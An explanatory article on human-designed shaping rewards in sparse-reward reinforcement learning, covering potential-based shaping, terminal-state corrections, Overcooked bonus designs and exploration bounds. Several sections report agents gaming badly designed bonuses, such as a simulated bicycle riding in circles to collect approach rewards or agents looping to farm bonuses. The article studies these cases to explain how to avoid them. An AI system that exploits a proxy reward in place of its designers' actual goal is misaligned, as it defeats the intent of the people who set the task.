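# Human-designed shaping rewards in sparse-reward reinforcement learning

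## What is a shaping reward, and why is one needed?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward is a number the program receives after it acts. In many tasks, the obvious reward comes only at the end. A chess program gets +1 for a win and nothing for the moves before it, and a robot learning to insert a peg gets +1 once the peg is in the hole. A shaping reward is an extra reward that a human designer adds along the way, for steps the designer believes lead to success. It is based on a heuristic, or rule of thumb, such as that capturing pieces helps to win or that a peg near the hole is better than one far from it. Shaping rewards can make an otherwise hopeless task learnable, but a badly chosen one can also change the goal the program ends up pursuing.

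### The basic terms

The learning program is the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. At each time step the agent observes the state of the environment (where the pieces stand, what is in the pot), picks an action and receives a reward, which is often zero. Its policy is the rule by which it picks: for every state, a probability for each possible action. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, such as one game. Over an episode the agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards with later ones counting for less:

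G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ the reward at the second, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. At the common setting of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its full value. The value function gives the return the agent can expect from each state if it follows its policy. Most algorithms learn an estimate of this function alongside the policy, because the return of any single episode depends heavily on chance.

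The task reward is the reward that defines success. Where it comes only at the end of the episode and is zero before that, it is a sparse terminal reward. A designer who adds shaping trains the agent on a sum:

total reward = task reward + w × shaping reward

The number w is the shaping weight. At w = 0 the agent faces the original task.

### Finding the reward, and knowing what earned it

An agent might have to travel down a corridor with ten junctions, turning left or right at each one. One turn is correct, and the other ends the episode. The agent receives a reward of +1 for passing all ten junctions and 0 otherwise. An untrained agent guesses at each junction, so it succeeds with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or once in 1,024 episodes on average. Each added junction doubles the expected number of episodes needed for a success, so a corridor with twenty junctions takes 1,048,576.

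The agent has nothing to learn from until its first success, a difficulty known as the problem of exploration. A run that fails at the tenth junction returns zero, just like a run that fails at the first, so comparing episodes does not show which turns are better. After 1,000 episodes, there is still a 38 per cent chance that the agent has never seen a reward. A guessing agent's chance of success is one in 1,024 at the entrance and one in two at the last junction, but the rewards it has received so far do not reflect this difference in value between the states.

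Even small tasks can be hard to learn from a sparse reward. In *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues, 2020), an agent on an 8-by-8 grid had to gather lettuce and carrots and combine them into a salad. It received a reward of 100 for the finished salad and none for the ingredients. The agent solved 12 per cent of the test tasks when trained in ordinary episodes that restart from the beginning. When trained in one long run without restarts, it solved none and often got stuck in the corners of the map.

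Once an agent reaches the reward, it still has to work out which of its earlier actions led to it. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines this credit assignment problem as learning how an action influences an outcome from a finite amount of experience, and traces it to a 1961 paper by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. In the corridor, credit is easy to assign because a successful run needs every one of its ten turns. It is harder to assign in a small example from the survey, where the agent makes a series of two-way choices but the first alone determines whether it ends on the square that gives a reward of 1. An agent that guesses finds the reward easily, but each success credits the later, irrelevant choices along with the first, so the agent has to compare many episodes to learn which choice mattered.

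*Sequence Modeling of Temporal Credit Assignment for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives two separate reasons why algorithms get stuck on long games. A delayed reward becomes diluted over time and barely affects the states far from it, and without any short-term reward the agent has no information to guide its exploration.

Suppose the designer of the corridor adds a reward of 0.1 for each correct turn. Half of all episodes now earn something at the first junction, and near misses score higher than early failures: a run that fails at the fifth junction returns 0.4, while one that fails at the second returns 0.1. An idealised agent that repeats any rewarded turn and guesses everywhere else makes one wrong guess per junction on average, so it gets through ten junctions in about 11 episodes and twenty in about 21. A real algorithm needs many more because it shifts its probabilities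 a little at a time, but the number of episodes now grows in proportion to the corridor's length instead of doubling with each junction. The bonus also helps with credit assignment, because it arrives at the step that earned it.

But the designer had to know the correct turns. Someone who knew all of them could write the policy directly, without any learning. In practice, designers know, or think they know, only some of the steps.

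### Where the word comes from

Animal trainers had met the same difficulty. An animal will not produce a complicated behaviour by chance, so the trainer rewards successive approximations to it. Fernandez (2020), in *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep*, credits the first use of the word "shaping" to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's article "How to Teach Animals". The paper describes the training of Fauna, a sheep who avoided people and whom the zoo wanted to stand still for brushing. The trainer rewarded her for moving closer, then for standing within 3 metres, then within 1.5 metres, and eventually for touching the brush and letting the trainer use it. At first the trainer rewarded her by walking away, then switched to food once she would eat with people nearby. An attempt to go straight from standing nearby to eating from the hand failed, and Fernandez went back to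 raising the requirement one step at a time. Fauna completed the whole sequence in 29 of the last 30 trials.

*Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) defines reward shaping in terms of this origin, as supplemental rewards that make a problem easier to learn. The analogy is loose in one respect, because Fernandez rewarded only the current step and kept advancing the requirement, whereas designers of game bonuses usually reward all the steps at once, from the first episode.

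### The usual forms of bonus

Many shaping rewards are based on distance. Ibrahim and colleagues mention a robot arm that should approach an object, and a maze where distance is the number of squares to the exit, counted along rows and columns. The designer can reward the agent at every step for being close to the goal, or only for the change in distance since the last step. An agent that stops near the goal keeps earning reward under the first scheme but not the second. Distance can also mislead the agent, for example when a wall blocks the straight line to the exit.

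When progress has no natural measure, designers reward events. A subgoal bonus is a shaping reward for an intermediate result, such as harvesting a resource. The agent may receive the bonus only the first time it achieves the result in an episode (a one-time milestone) or every time (a repeated bonus). A designer who also knows the right order can list the subgoals in that order and reward only the next one.

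Co-Reyes and colleagues tried several of these on their grid tasks. In the hunting task, the agent must pick up an axe and then catch a deer to get the task reward of 100. One design gave +1 for picking up the axe and, at every step, subtracted 0.01 times the agent's distance from the next subgoal, which was the axe until the agent held it and the deer after that. Nothing on the grid is more than 14 moves away, so this penalty never exceeded 0.14 a step. Another design, which they class as one-time shaping, gave +1 for picking up an object and subtracted 100 for dropping it, presumably because an agent could otherwise drop the axe and pick it up again for another +1. A simpler version gave the same +1 with no penalty for dropping the object.

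Designing a shaping reward takes knowledge that may be hard to get outside a simulator. Co-Reyes and colleagues note that shaping often relies on the positions of objects, which a robot may not be able to observe, or on knowing in advance which resources the task requires.

### A worked case: the Overcooked kitchen

Overcooked is a video game in which players run a kitchen together. For *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version to test how well trained agents cooperate with people, and other researchers now use it as a standard test of teamwork. Two cooks move about a grid. Each has six actions: moving in one of four directions, staying put, and "interact", whose effect depends on the tile in front of the cook. To make a soup, they put three onions in a pot, let it cook for 20 time steps, take the soup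 out with a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery gives both cooks a reward of 20.

Only delivering a soup earns a reward. A pair of good cooks can deliver many soups in a 400-step episode, so the reward isn't strictly terminal, but for beginners it effectively is. One soup takes at least nine correctly aimed uses of "interact", plus the walking in between: three to pick up onions, three to put them in the pot, one to fetch a dish, one to take out the soup and one to deliver it. In Forced Coordination, one of the five kitchens, neither cook can serve a soup alone, so both must happen to do their parts. The reward is also delayed. The third onion goes into the pot at least 20 steps before delivery, so with γ at 0.99, the setting that Carroll and colleagues used, the delivery reward of 20 has a discounted value of at most about 16 when that onion goes in. *CooT* (2025), a later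 study of cooperation in the same game, describes the reward as "extremely sparse" and reports that the delay often leads to poor performance when training steps are limited.

To speed up training, Carroll and colleagues added rewards for three events: putting an onion in the pot, picking up a dish while a soup is cooking, and taking the soup out with a dish. JaxMARL, a software library that many later studies use, gives 3 for an ingredient in the pot, 3 for a plate and 5 for a finished soup, according to *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026). A soup made without waste therefore earns 9 + 3 + 5 = 17 in shaping rewards on top of the 20 for delivery. The first reward now comes after two uses of "interact" instead of nine.

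Without the condition on the dish, a cook could earn rewards by fetching dishes that no soup needs. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) is stricter and counts a pick-up as useful only if no dish is lying on a counter and the cooks hold fewer dishes than there are soups under way. Each such condition adds more of the designer's assumptions about the game to the reward, and those assumptions can stop holding when the game changes. *OvercookedV2* (2025) introduced a version with several recipes and kept similar bonuses, but warns that the rewarded actions no longer always help, since a cook may be adding an ingredient that the current recipe does not call for. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) lists the bonuses in that version as 3, 3 and 5 again, with a penalty of 20 for delivering the wrong dish.

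Other papers use different rewards for the same kitchen. In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021), the cooks make tomato soup and get a bonus of 1 for each tomato they put in the pot, but no bonus for the later steps. *VS-Bench* (2025), a test of models that process both images and text, gives 2 for each useful step and 10 for the delivery, and counts the step rewards towards the reported score.

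| Design | Events that earn a bonus | Bonuses per soup | Delivery reward | Bonuses as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity* | 1 per tomato in the pot | 3 | 20 | 13% |
| JaxMARL amounts | 3 per ingredient in the pot, 3 for a plate, 5 for taking out the soup | 17 | 20 | 46% |
| *VS-Bench* | 2 per onion in the pot, 2 for a dish, 2 for plating the soup | 10 | 10 | 50% |

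No theory determines how large these rewards should be. *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026) treats their sizes as free choices and gives different agents different weights, from 0 to 10, on six terms: the three kitchen events, and closeness to the dish dispenser, to a pot and to a soup. The JaxMARL set-up in *State Blocking* has the same kinds of distance term but sets them all to zero.

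### How researchers train and rate the agents

Carroll and colleagues reduced their bonuses linearly to zero over the first few million time steps. This is called annealing, which means reducing the shaping weight during training, usually to zero, so that the agent finishes training on the task reward alone. They trained the cooks in self-play, where an agent's opponents, or its partners in a cooperative game, are current or past copies of itself.

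The training algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which most of the shaping studies discussed here also use. PPO collects a batch of experience, makes actions that turned out better than expected more probable and the others less so, and removes the incentive to change any action's probability by more than a fixed percentage of its old value in one update. Carroll and colleagues use 5 per cent, and *State Blocking* uses 20 per cent. PPO learns from differences between what happened and what the value function predicted, so a batch in which every episode returns zero provides almost no information about which actions to prefer.

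The number of soups delivered is an absolute score. Competitive games have no such score because a win depends as much on the opponent as on the winner, so researchers rate agents by their results against one another. An Elo rating, which comes from chess, is a single number per player, adjusted after each game. The gap between two players' ratings predicts the result. For example, a player who is 200 rating points ahead should score about 76 per cent of the available game points. Microsoft's TrueSkill keeps two numbers per player, an estimate of skill and the uncertainty of that estimate, and can also rate individual members of a team.

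## Which bonuses leave the goal unchanged, and which change it?

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent earned a bonus whenever it headed for the goal and lost nothing when it turned back. The agent learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point, which earned it reward on each approach to the goal and no penalty while moving away. Randløv and Alstrøm pointed out that circling was a good policy under these rewards.

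### Why a loop can pay

The problem can occur with just two places, A and B. Suppose A is two steps from the goal and B is one step from it. Reaching the goal earns a task reward of 1 and ends the episode. The designer adds a bonus of 0.1 for every move from A to B, and the discount factor γ is 0.99.

An agent that rides straight from A to the goal earns 0.1 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.09. An agent that shuttles between A and B forever earns 0.1 on every second step, for a total of 0.1 / (1 − 0.99²), or about 5.03. The best policy under the combined reward therefore never reaches the goal. A smaller bonus fixes this only if it is below about 0.02, or 2 per cent of the task reward.

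Without discounting, a loop that gives any net reward, however small, can outweigh any finite goal reward if the agent repeats it enough times. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give an undiscounted version of the bicycle problem in which every step has a reward of −1, a step forward adds a bonus of 3, and reaching the goal adds 100. A step forward followed by a step back gives a net reward of 1, so the agent can collect more by repeating the two steps indefinitely than by going to the goal.

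To cancel the reward for moving from A to B and back, the designer has to penalize the move back and discount the bonus for the move forward. If the penalty is 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the bonus should be 0.099, because the penalty comes one step later and counts for only 0.099. With a bonus of 0.1, the agent would still gain 0.001 per lap.

### The potential-based form

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, to say how promising it is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the shaping reward

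F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the two-place example, Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 0.1. By the theorem, the same policies are optimal with and without this extra reward, a property called policy invariance. It holds even if the designer chooses a potential that rates the states badly.

The proof is a sum in which nearly everything cancels. Take an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N. Its discounted shaping rewards are

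[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts that, and so on to the end. Only two terms survive:

total shaping = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the task never ends, γᴺ shrinks to zero, so the first term vanishes as long as the potentials are bounded. The other term depends only on the starting state, which the agent doesn't choose. Shaping therefore adds the same constant to the return of every policy, without changing their ranking.

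The same cancellation works from any later state. Let Q(s, a) be the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. With shaping, this Q-value becomes

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The correction Φ(s) is the same for every action in s, so the best action remains the best. Klassen notes that the identity holds for every policy, not just the optimal one. A policy therefore falls short of the best return by the same amount with or without shaping.

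### A short path in numbers

Suppose an agent starts three steps from a goal that gives a reward of 10, with γ set to 0.9 to make the discounting visible. The designer sets each state's potential to the negative of its distance from the goal, so the potentials along the path are −3, −2, −1 and 0. The first step toward the goal earns a bonus of 0.9 × (−2) − (−3) = 1.2.

| Behaviour | Shaping rewards in order | Discounted shaping | Discounted task reward | Total |
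|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 1.2, 1.1, 1 | 3 | 8.10 | 11.10 |
| One step forward, one back, then straight there | 1.2, −0.7, 1.2, 1.1, 1 | 3 | 6.56 | 9.56 |
| Standing still for ever | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, … | 3 | 0 | 3 |

All three behaviours receive a total shaping reward of 3, which is the negative of the starting state's potential. The detour reduces the agent's return by 1.54 with or without shaping.

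In the last row, the agent earns 0.3 a step for doing nothing. A cycle of states can earn shaping reward under this scheme, and with negative potentials it often does. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns against the common statement that it earns none. But the agent would have collected the same total by going to the goal, so it gains nothing by staying in the cycle.

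### What the converse requires

The theorem's converse also holds. If a bonus for moving between states cannot be derived from any potential, then it changes the best policy in some environment with some task reward. One example is the bonus that rewards progress without penalizing moves back, which changes the best policy in the environment with the loop between A and B.

Apart from multiplying the task reward by a positive number, only bonuses that come from a potential are safe in every possible environment. Bahrpeyma points out that people often read too much into this result, which does not mean that every useful bonus must come from a potential. A designer who knows how the environment works can use other forms safely. For instance, in the corridor of ten junctions, where a wrong turn ends the episode, a bonus of 0.1 for each correct turn does not fit any potential. It still leaves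 the best policy unchanged, because the corridor has no way back and every bonus lies on the only route to the reward. If the designer added a door through which the agent could return to the first junction, the same bonus could reward the agent for circling endlessly.

### The state in which an episode ends

The proof relies on γᴺΦ(s_N) vanishing in a task that never ends. Most tasks that need shaping end, so this term stays in the return. It depends on the final state, which depends on the agent's actions.

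*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which an agent in a state with potential 0 chooses between two endings. The first has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. Without shaping, the agent should choose the first. With shaping, the first is worth 100 + 10γ and the second 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the second whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. At γ = 0.99, the first is worth 109.9 and the second 990.

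The solution is to treat the potential as zero in whatever state the episode ends. The shaping reward on the last step then cancels the accumulated gains if the potential has risen along the way, or makes up the losses if it has fallen. In his 2010 doctoral thesis, Grześ had instead proposed giving no shaping reward for the final step. The later paper explains that this fails because an agent that reaches a state with a potential of 1,000 just before the worthless ending keeps the shaping reward it received for getting there.

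The rule also applies when a time limit ends an episode. The state where the episode stops must have zero potential, although the same state keeps its usual potential in any episode that continues past it. Some researchers omit this correction if the limit is long. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), a study of navigation with a limited view, bounds the term left by omitting it at a limit of 324 steps by γ³²⁴ times the largest potential, or about 4 per cent of that potential at γ = 0.99.

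With several learning agents, the counterpart of an optimal policy is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no single agent can profit by deviating. Potential-based shaping preserves these equilibria too, but only under the same rule. In a two-player game described by Grześ, the players get 10 if their actions match and −10 if they don't, while the first player can secure 9 alone. Ending at −10 is not an equilibrium, since the first player would rather take the 9. But if that ending is given a potential of 30, it is worth 20 with no discounting, and deliberately failing to match becomes an equilibrium.

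*PhysEDA* (Yang, 2026) makes this mistake when training an agent to place capacitors on a chip, with a simulator that scores only the finished layout. The potential is higher when capacitors are near the point of measurement and lower when they are bunched together. Yang states that the optimal policy is unchanged for any potential, but the proof compares only episodes that end in the same state. Different placements end in different layouts with different potentials, and the method does not set the final potential to zero. The agent therefore optimises a combination of the simulator's score and the final potential, which reflects the designer's view of a good layout. The weight on the potential falls during training to a small minimum but not to zero. The bonus still improved the simulator's score on the larger grid from −15.70 to −17.40 (lower is better), even though the guarantee does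 not hold.

*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) keeps non-zero potentials in the final states so that shaping has a stronger effect on learning speed. As a result, the best policy is no longer guaranteed to stay the same.

### A head start that wears off

Potential-based shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return, which makes it puzzling that it should help at all. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, gave a precise answer for Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table with one estimated Q-value for each state and action. After each step from s to s′ with reward r, the algorithm computes an error and moves the entry for the chosen action by a fraction α of it:

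error = r + γ × (highest entry for s′) − (entry for s and a)

Wiewiora compared a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with each entry in its table raised by the potential of that entry's state. Given the same experiences, the two learners make the same changes to their tables.

On the short path, for example, suppose the shaped learner's table is all zeros when it takes its first step forward. It receives a shaping reward of 1.2, so its error is 1.2 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1.2. The unshaped learner starts with entries of −3 for the first state and −2 for the next, and it receives no reward. Its error is also 1.2, since 0 + 0.9 × (−2) − (−3) = 1.2. In general, the shaping reward adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the shaped learner's error, and the unshaped learner's different starting entries add the same amount to its error. So if the two tables have changed equally so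 far, their next changes are equal too.

The tables still differ by Φ(s), but this difference is the same for every action in a state. Any rule that selects actions by comparing their entries therefore gives the same choices from either table. Such rules include always taking the highest entry, taking it except for occasional random moves, and the common rule that gives higher entries a higher probability.

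So a potential works as an initial estimate of which states are good, and experience gradually replaces it. With α at 0.1, each update keeps 90 per cent of the old entry, so after 22 updates the starting value has less than a tenth of its original weight. The help from a good potential is therefore temporary, and so is the harm from a bad one, provided the agent keeps visiting the states concerned.

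The starting values matter most before the agent first reaches the goal, and poor ones can greatly delay that. Wiewiora cites earlier results on goal-finding tasks. If the starting values are too low, the time to find the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they are too high and the environment has no randomness, the time grows only polynomially, because each action that turns out worse than expected loses value and the agent moves on to one it has not tried.

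The ideal potential is the optimal value function. With it, every state has a value of zero under optimal play, so the agent has almost nothing left to learn. Designers don't have that function, but they can try to approximate it. Klassen describes how Ng and colleagues did this on a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and a move goes in the intended direction about 80 per cent of the time. Their potential was minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8.

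They treated subgoals similarly. In another grid, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach the goal, and the potential depended on how many flags it had. If the whole task takes about 40 steps, their formula gives a potential of −36 at the start and raises it by 8 for each flag. This amounts to a bonus of about 8 per flag, in a form that cannot change the best policy.

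Bahrpeyma notes that Wiewiora's equivalence does not automatically carry over to neural networks, where changing the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others. With these networks, even adding a constant to the potential can affect how fast the agent learns, although in theory it makes no difference.

The effect of shaping also depends on how an algorithm evaluates actions. When the final potential is zero, shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the return that follows state s, whatever the agent does there. An algorithm that evaluates actions only by the complete returns that followed them therefore gets no new information about which action is better. In the corridor, a run that failed at the ninth junction would have the same shaping total as one that failed at the first. Shaping guides the agent only when the algorithm also learns from its own estimate of the next state's value,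 as Q-learning does. Yang's chip-placing agent used an algorithm that relies on complete returns, so much of its improvement may have come from a nonzero final potential, which the theorem rules out.

### Bonuses outside the theorem

Many designers use simpler bonuses that reward an event and never subtract the reward if the agent undoes it. Others subtract far more than the original reward. Co-Reyes and colleagues, for example, gave a reward of 1 for getting an axe and a penalty of 100 for dropping it. If holding the axe had a potential of 1, dropping it would subtract only 1, which is enough to prevent the loop. The larger penalty would also discourage an agent from putting down the axe when the task required it.

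In Overcooked, the usual bonuses for intermediate steps add 17 to the reward for each delivered soup, and the cooks keep them. In a potential-based version, the potential would rise as the soup progressed and fall back on delivery, so the shaping would roughly cancel over each soup. The usual bonuses still mostly encourage the same behavior as the task reward, because cooks cannot deliver a soup without completing those steps.

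An agent cannot collect a milestone bonus repeatedly by going in a loop if the bonus is given only once per episode. The bonus can still change which route the agent prefers, as *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out in a discussion of rewards written by language models. Suppose a goal worth 1 is 10 steps away by a short route and 20 by a longer one, with γ at 0.99. The short route is worth 0.91 and the long one 0.83. If the designer adds a one-time bonus of 0.2 for an object five steps along the longer route, that route is now worth 1.02 and the agent takes it. Any bonus above about 0.09 reverses the choice. If the designer rewarded the object because players usually need it, the bonus does harm only when they don't.

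Bonuses given on every step can also favour longer episodes. Suppose an agent stands next to a goal worth 1 and receives a small reward c for each step it stays there. With γ at 0.99, waiting for ever is worth 100c, so the agent should never enter the goal if c is above 0.01. A limit of 100 steps raises this threshold only to about 0.016. A penalty on every step can instead make ending the episode attractive, even when the only quick way to end it is to fail.

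### Taking the bonuses back on success

Some designs keep event bonuses and correct for them afterwards. In *ELLA*, Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh (2021) train an agent to follow written instructions in a small grid world, such as putting a red ball next to a green key. The agent receives a bonus λ for completing simpler instructions that seem relevant, such as going to the red ball. They pay at most one bonus per simple instruction in each episode, citing the circling bicycle as the reason.

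When the agent completes the whole task, the final reward is reduced by the sum of all the bonuses it has received, each scaled up to offset discounting. For example, if γ is 0.99 and the agent receives a bonus of λ at steps 5 and 10 and succeeds at step 20, the deduction is λ × (0.99⁻¹⁵ + 0.99⁻¹⁰), or about 2.27λ. A successful episode therefore has the same return as it would without shaping, so the agent gains nothing by collecting extra bonuses on the way to success.

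Failed episodes keep their bonuses. Mirchandani and colleagues considered taking these back as well, which would have been safe, but every failure would then have returned zero and the bonuses might no longer have helped the agent explore. Instead they limit the size of λ, so that even a failure that collects every available bonus is worth less than the slowest possible success:

λ < γᴴ × r_H / number of simple instructions

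H is the maximum length of an episode, and r_H is the reward for succeeding at the last moment. In one of Mirchandani and colleagues' tasks, H is 128, there are 36 simple instructions, and r_H is 2, compared with almost 20 for a very fast success. If γ is 0.99, λ has to be below about 0.015. A bonus that small may not guide the agent much. The researchers suggest relaxing the bound when the designer knows roughly how long the task should take or how many of the instructions can apply.

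The bound works where a good agent can always succeed. In a competitive game even the best policy sometimes loses, so it is not enough to keep the bonuses in each loss below the value of a win. Suppose a win is worth 1. One policy wins 50 per cent of its games and collects no bonuses in its losses, while another wins 49 per cent and collects 0.05 in each loss. The weaker policy has the higher return, at about 0.516 against 0.5.

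Bahrpeyma describes a more general method, generalised reward matching, that avoids this problem by subtracting every bonus back out before the episode ends, whether or not the agent succeeded. This restores the guarantee for episodic tasks, but it also removes the extra return that Mirchandani and colleagues wanted to keep for failed attempts that made progress.

### The best policy and the policy that training finds

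All these guarantees concern the policy that would be best if the agent could calculate every return correctly. A real agent starts with wrong estimates and trains for a limited time, so it may stop far from the optimum. Bahrpeyma describes the theorem as a safety result that does not establish any benefit.

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* shows how a potential that satisfies every condition can still mislead an agent early in training. The agent must cross a grid to a goal without stepping into lava, which ends the episode. The potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled to start at −1, and it is zero at the end of an episode, as the rule requires. From halfway across, a step forward earns a shaping reward of at most 0.12, while stepping into the lava earns 0.5 because the potential jumps from −0.5 to zero.

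An agent with accurate estimates would not take the 0.5, because by walking on it could collect the same total shaping and the task reward as well. An untrained agent has not learned this yet. The discounted shaping total is 1 whether the episode ends in the lava or at the goal, so only the task reward distinguishes the two outcomes, and the agent has to reach the goal before it can learn the value of that reward.

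## How much faster do agents learn with shaping, and why?

Shaping can make learning several times faster, make no difference, or prevent it. It helps most when the bonus steers an agent away from parts of the environment that do not lead to the reward and where it would otherwise spend much of its time.

### What a good estimate saves

In the worst case, even the best general-purpose exploration methods must visit every state at least once, because the reward could be anywhere. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) works out how much a designer's estimates can shorten that search.

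One analysis of shaping starts from UCBVI, an algorithm for environments small enough to list every state. UCBVI counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state and adds an exploration bonus that shrinks as the count rises. The agent therefore overestimates the value of actions it has rarely tried, so it tries them and either finds a reward or lowers its estimate.

Gupta and colleagues gave this algorithm a designer's estimate Ṽ(s) of the best return available from each state. If V*(s) is the true best return, they assume that the designer never underestimates it by more than a factor β:

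V*(s) ≤ β × Ṽ(s) for every state s

The modified algorithm, UCBVI-Shaped, uses the estimates to shrink the exploration bonuses where the designer expects low returns and to cap the agent's own estimate for each state at β × Ṽ(s). It never adds Ṽ to the reward, so the analysis measures how much a heuristic's information helps and does not directly cover the bonuses that designers usually add to the reward.

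Suppose the agent is at a fork where the right path leads to a return of 10 and the left path to at most 4, and the designer has estimated this correctly. If β is 2, the cap on the left path is 8. The agent's optimistic estimate for the right path stays at 10 or above, so it stops turning left once it has tried that turn often enough to learn where it leads. It also stops visiting the states it can reach only by turning left, even if there are thousands of them. If β is 3, the cap is 12, which is above 10, so the agent cannot use the estimates to rule out the left path.

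The same β applies to every state, so it must be large enough to correct the designer's worst underestimate. If the designer rates even one state at a third of its true value, β must be 3, which is too large to rule out the left path in this example. Shaping also reduces exploration less when the estimates only just rule out a path. Raising β from 2 to 2.4 lifts the cap to 9.6 and shrinks the margin below 10 from 2 to 0.4. The limit on how often the agent may still try the left turn is proportional to β² divided by the square of the margin, so it rises 36-fold.

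Gupta and colleagues measure learning by regret, which is the total return the agent loses over T episodes by not behaving optimally from the start. Without constants, logarithms and a second term that grows only logarithmically with T, the upper bounds on regret are:

UCBVI: H × H × √(S × A × T)

UCBVI-Shaped: H × βṼ_max × √(S_remain × A × T)

H is the length of an episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and Ṽ_max the designer's highest estimate. S_remain is the number of states that the estimates cannot rule out. Under the bound, the number of episodes needed to bring the average loss per episode below a fixed level is proportional to S_remain and to the square of βṼ_max. If the estimates rule out half of the states in a maze, the bound therefore requires half as many episodes.

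With a sparse terminal reward, replacing H with βṼ_max takes almost no knowledge, although it looks like the larger gain. If the only reward is 1 at the end, a designer can estimate every state's value as 1 and satisfy the assumption with β = 1. This replaces an H of perhaps 100 with 1, even though the estimates contain no information about the route. Only the reduction in states reflects knowledge of where the goal is.

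Simulations in small mazes fit this account. The researchers made their estimates by multiplying the true values by random factors, with β at 1.5 or 1.9. UCBVI-Shaped generally had less regret than UCBVI, and the cap usually contributed more than the smaller exploration bonuses. The gain was large when the agent started in the middle of a long corridor with the goal at one end, because the estimates ruled out the other half. It was much smaller when the agent started at the end opposite the goal, because there was no wrong direction to rule out. Very large errors in the estimates slowed learning, especially in the corridors, where few paths lead to the goal.

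### Two ways to measure distance

PPO has no such cap and can follow a misleading bonus for a long time. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* reports 160 PPO runs on small grids in which only the shaping reward and the agent's field of view varied. The researchers registered their main comparisons before starting.

On each 9-by-9 grid, a barrier with a single opening separates the agent from the goal in the opposite corner. The barrier is a wall in SimpleCrossing and a line of deadly lava in LavaCrossing. The layout changes each episode. The agent sees only a square of 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 cells and has no memory. It receives a task reward of at most 1 for reaching the goal, and slightly less if it takes longer.

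The experiment compared two potentials, each equal to the negative distance to the goal and scaled to start at −1. One used the straight-line distance, and the other used the length of the shortest path around the obstacles. Another condition rewarded straight-line progress but did not penalize moving back.

The table shows the average success rate over the 3 million training steps and, in brackets, how many of ten runs never learned the task.

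| Shaping | LavaCrossing, 7×7 view | LavaCrossing, 5×5 view | SimpleCrossing, 7×7 view | SimpleCrossing, 5×5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 (1) | 0.44 (2) | 0.89 (0) | 0.94 (0) |
| Straight-line potential | 0.45 (3) | 0.45 (1) | 0.90 (0) | 0.82 (0) |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 (0) | 0.79 (0) | 0.88 (0) | 0.65 (3) |
| Progress bonus without charge for moving back | 0.00 (10) | not run | 0.00 (10) | not run |

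On LavaCrossing, the shortest-path potential raised the average by 0.27 to 0.39 compared with no shaping or the straight-line potential, depending on the comparison and the agent's view. The smallest gain was barely statistically significant (p = 0.0499), but the same comparison with the smaller view gave a clearer result (p = 0.007). Part of the improvement was in reliability rather than speed. With the larger view, agents reached the goal in 93 per cent of episodes at the end of training, compared with 76 per cent without shaping.

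The straight-line potential had no detectable effect on LavaCrossing. With only ten runs per condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

The unshaped agents' failures help to explain why the shortest-path potential worked better. Unshaped agents with the larger view died in 61 per cent of episodes during the first 50,000 steps, but they soon learned to avoid the lava. After that, most failures were timeouts, and in 88 per cent of those the agent had not crossed the barrier. The agent needed to find the opening, and the shortest-path potential rises along the route through it, while the straight-line potential often rises towards the lava beside the opening. Straight-line distance is a good guide over most of the grid but fails at the barrier, where the agent needs help.

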